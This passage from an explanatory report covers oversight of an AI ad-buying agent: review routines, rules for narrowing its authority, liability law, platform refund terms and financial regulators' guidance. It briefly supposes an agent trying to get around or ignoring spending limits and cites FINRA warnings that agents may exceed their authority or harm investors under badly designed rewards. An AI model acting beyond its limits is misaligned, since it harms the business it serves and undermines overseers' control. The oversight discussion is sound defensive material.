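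Each cause needs its own fix. The gateway should reject budget or bid increases based on spending figures more than an hour old. Pacing software should calculate the multiplier, and the gateway should not start until it has loaded every limit in the mandate. If the retailer only replaced the language model, the new model could still rely on a stale report, and the hourly cap would still be missing.

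### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A good purchasing decision can still lose money. Suppose the agent pays $2,000 for a block of impressions that has a 70% chance of bringing $4,000 in profit before advertising costs and a 30% chance of bringing nothing. The average return is $2,800, so the retailer should want the agent to buy such blocks whenever the retailer can afford the loss, even though about three in ten will bring nothing.

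Bad decisions also sometimes turn out well. If a celebrity had praised the retailer's shoes on that Tuesday morning, bidding at full value might have produced a record day. The decision would have been just as bad, but a reviewer who looked only at losses would have missed it.

A reviewer should judge an agent's decision before seeing its result. The reviewer can use the log to check whether the data were recent enough, whether the mandate allowed the action and whether the action followed from the figures. The log can't fully show why the model acted, since a reasoning trace may omit the real cause.

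Some bad days have causes that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see. For example, the terms Google introduced in Australia in November 2023 let it run tests that affect prices and bid adjustments without telling the advertiser.

### A review routine

Each morning, software should compare the gateway's record of spending with the platform's report and the shop's orders, and later with the invoice. It should compare hourly totals. In the example, the retailer's budget and the platform's charge were both $6,000, so a check of the daily total would have found nothing wrong.

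People should then review every case that software flags, along with a random sample of the rest, because flags catch only the faults that someone thought to write a rule for. Auditors often sample by dollar amount, so that every dollar has the same chance of selection. If software starts at a random point and picks every thousandth dollar the campaign spends, a day's spending of $6,000 gives six cases to review. A purchase of $1,000 or more is always selected, while a $50 purchase has a 5% chance.

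Software should also calculate what a simple autobidder would have done with the same data. This comparison would have flagged the problem at 5 a.m. on the lost morning, when the agent chose 1 and the autobidder would have chosen 0.55. The operator can also replay a month of auctions with both sets of bids. This removes much of the noise from comparing different days, though it assumes that rivals wouldn't have reacted to the different bids.

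The retailer should decide in advance which findings will narrow the agent's authority. It might use these rules:

- If the agent tries to get around a limit, it may only make recommendations until it passes a retest.
- If reviewers find two bad decisions of the same kind in a month, a person must approve every action of that kind.
- If an action has no complete log entry, software pauses the agent and conventional bidding takes over for up to a day.
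- If a month of replays shows no gain over the autobidder, the agent loses permission to adjust bids. It can still read briefs and pause campaigns.

Under these rules, the agent can lose its authority for bad decisions, missing records or a lack of benefit, but not for an unlucky purchase. A long run of poor sales should still pause the agent, as in the live trial, while people look for the cause. A named person should decide when to restore the lost authority.

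### Whether the retailer is bound by its agent's purchases

In most cases the retailer has to honour what its agent buys. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two parties' software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what the software did or the resulting terms. The law firm Proskauer notes that New York has its own statute, and that federal law also recognizes contracts made by software if its actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

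UETA's exception for mistakes may let individuals cancel a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The exception helps a shopper more than a retailer whose agent deals directly with a platform's software, because no individual takes part in that exchange.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in a model law it adopted in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows what future legislation may look like. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree on who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not by itself an excuse.

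An optional article protects the user in extreme cases. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a misplaced decimal point leads the retailer's agent to offer $400 per thousand impressions to a publisher that normally charges $4. The publisher should realize this is a mistake. If the agent offers $6, the publisher has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the retailer has to pay.

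Businesses can settle such questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" in a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The choice matters if, for example, the contract allows agents to place orders of up to $20,000, the retailer has limited its own agent to $5,000, and the agent orders $12,000 of impressions:

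| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the $12,000 order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits in the contract | No |
| Is one the parties could not reasonably expect | It depends on their past dealings |
| Departs from the limits the user set under the contract | Yes |

A publisher would probably resist the third definition, because it can't see the retailer's private limit. The retailer would also need its audit trail to prove that the $5,000 limit was in force at the time.

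US courts have started to consider to whom an agent's actions should be attributed. On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that had kept an agent made by the AI company Perplexity off Amazon's website. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This fits the general pattern of attributing an agent's actions to its user, but the case concerned computer-access law and doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase.

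### What platforms refund

Platform terms leave most of the risk with the advertiser. Google told advertisers that its new terms, in force since July 1, 2026, reinforce their obligation to review, approve or remove campaigns that Google's features generate automatically. The terms make no exception for agencies (PPC Land, 2026).

Under the earlier Australian terms, an advertiser had to dispute a charge within 60 days of the invoice or give up the claim, as far as the law allowed. Successful claims generally brought advertising credits, which expired after another 60 days. The terms excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability for most other losses at three months of charges or A$25,000, whichever was greater.

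The terms also included a formula for display ads when Google counted over 10% more impressions than the advertiser's own ad server:

*credit* = (90% of *Google's count* − *advertiser's count*) × *average price*

If Google counts a million impressions at $5 per thousand and the retailer's server counts 800,000, the disputed impressions cost $1,000. The retailer gets a $500 credit, but only if it has kept its own count.

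Cancelled ads would "generally cease serving within 8 business hours", and the advertiser had to pay for any that ran in the meantime. At $500 an hour, eight more hours would cost $4,000, and a delay over a weekend could cost much more. Pausing a campaign may work faster, but the retailer should test how long each command takes before relying on either.

Advertisers elsewhere need to check their own version of the terms. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026) includes a summary by Google's Gemini model comparing the old and new terms. According to that summary, Google now grants credits at its reasonable discretion, and a 30-day liability cap covers only the account in dispute. These points need checking against the contract because a language model wrote the summary.

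A platform might not refund an advertiser in full even when it admits fault. After Meta's overspending error in 2023, six agency executives told AdExchanger they expected refunds of about half to two thirds of that day's spending. For the account that had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m., this would be $30,000 to $40,000. Google and Meta call such payments refunds but make them in ad credits, according to a critical opinion piece in AdExchanger. Credits are worth little to an advertiser that no longer trusts the platform.

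### Agencies and vendors

A retailer that is bound to pay the publisher can still try to recover the money from someone else. UNCITRAL's model law doesn't affect claims against the provider of an automated system, but the contract with the provider usually decides whether such a claim can succeed. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user, but a retailer can't count on that.

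A liability cap can make even a favourable contract nearly useless. Suppose a vendor charges a retailer $1,000 a month for an agent that controls $360,000 a month in spending, and limits its liability to a year's fees. The retailer can recover at most $12,000, or one day's budget. The retailer could negotiate a higher cap for losses caused by the agent ignoring its limits, or give the agent a smaller budget.

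Using an agency adds another contract. Under the Australian terms, an agency that advertised for a client without binding the client to Google's terms had to meet the client's obligations itself. It also had to report the client's spending on Google at least once a month. PPC Land (2026) reports that from February 3, 2027, Meta will require agencies and ad-buying tools to disclose spending and campaign settings to advertisers who ask for them. That will let a retailer check an agency's account of what happened, but monthly figures or settings alone wouldn't have explained the lost morning. The agency contract should therefore give the retailer access to the full audit trail.

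The table shows who would probably bear the loss in four cases, unless a contract provides otherwise.

| What went wrong | Who pays first | Who may owe the money back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought badly within its limits | Retailer | Usually nobody |
| The vendor's software ignored a limit | Retailer | Vendor, up to its liability cap |
| The agency left out the hourly cap | Retailer or agency, depending on who holds the account | Agency, if it broke its contract |
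| The platform exceeded its own billing limit | Retailer, until the credit arrives | Platform |

The audit trail matters most in the second and third cases, because the retailer has to show which limit should have applied and who failed to apply it.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and to let the people overseeing them understand, override and stop them. Companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

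These duties don't apply to ordinary ad bidding or securities trading, because neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list focuses on risks to people's health, safety and rights rather than the advertiser's financial risk, so the duties don't cover an agent that buys ads for a shoe seller, even if it controls millions of dollars.

The list does include systems for placing targeted job advertisements. If the retailer used the same agent to advertise vacancies and choose who sees them, the duties could apply. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. This exemption might cover an agent that only spreads a recruitment budget over the month, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

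An amendment has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including job advertising, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Trading firms have had record-keeping duties for years. The EU algorithmic-trading regulation that requires the pre-trade controls described earlier also makes high-frequency firms keep detailed records of their orders for five years.

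### What financial regulators have said about agents

In the United States, FINRA (2025) added a chapter on generative AI to its annual oversight report, published in December 2025. The chapter, *GenAI*, confirms that existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply when a broker uses AI. It warns that agents may act beyond their authority, that badly designed rewards may lead them to harm investors, and that long chains of reasoning can make decisions hard to audit.

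FINRA suggests, without adding new requirements, that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, tracking agents' actions, and deciding where a person should step in. These suggestions cover much of the audit trail above, but FINRA doesn't specify a format or list the approver and the final charge as separate fields.

On January 27, 2026, FINRA published further observations on agents, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* covers agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. FINRA asked firms for feedback to inform future guidance, so its position may change.

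Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has focused on consumers. In December 2025 it warned that banks' race to adopt agents creates new risks for retail customers (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In March 2026 it said it would consider whether payments by agents need new rules. Payment Expert (2026) calls this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply its existing rules, and adds that questions of consent and liability remain unresolved.

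In July 2026, the FCA published the outcome of its Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the move towards more autonomous systems will require careful analysis of governance, outsourcing and accountability. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA expects agents to support trading as well, and says that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear".

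None of this guidance covers a retailer's advertising. If a retailer wants its agency or vendor to keep records as carefully as a broker does, it has to require that in the contract and specify who stores the log, how long they keep it and how quickly they must hand it over after a loss. With a 60-day deadline for disputing charges, the retailer could lose its claim if the vendor takes three months to produce the log.
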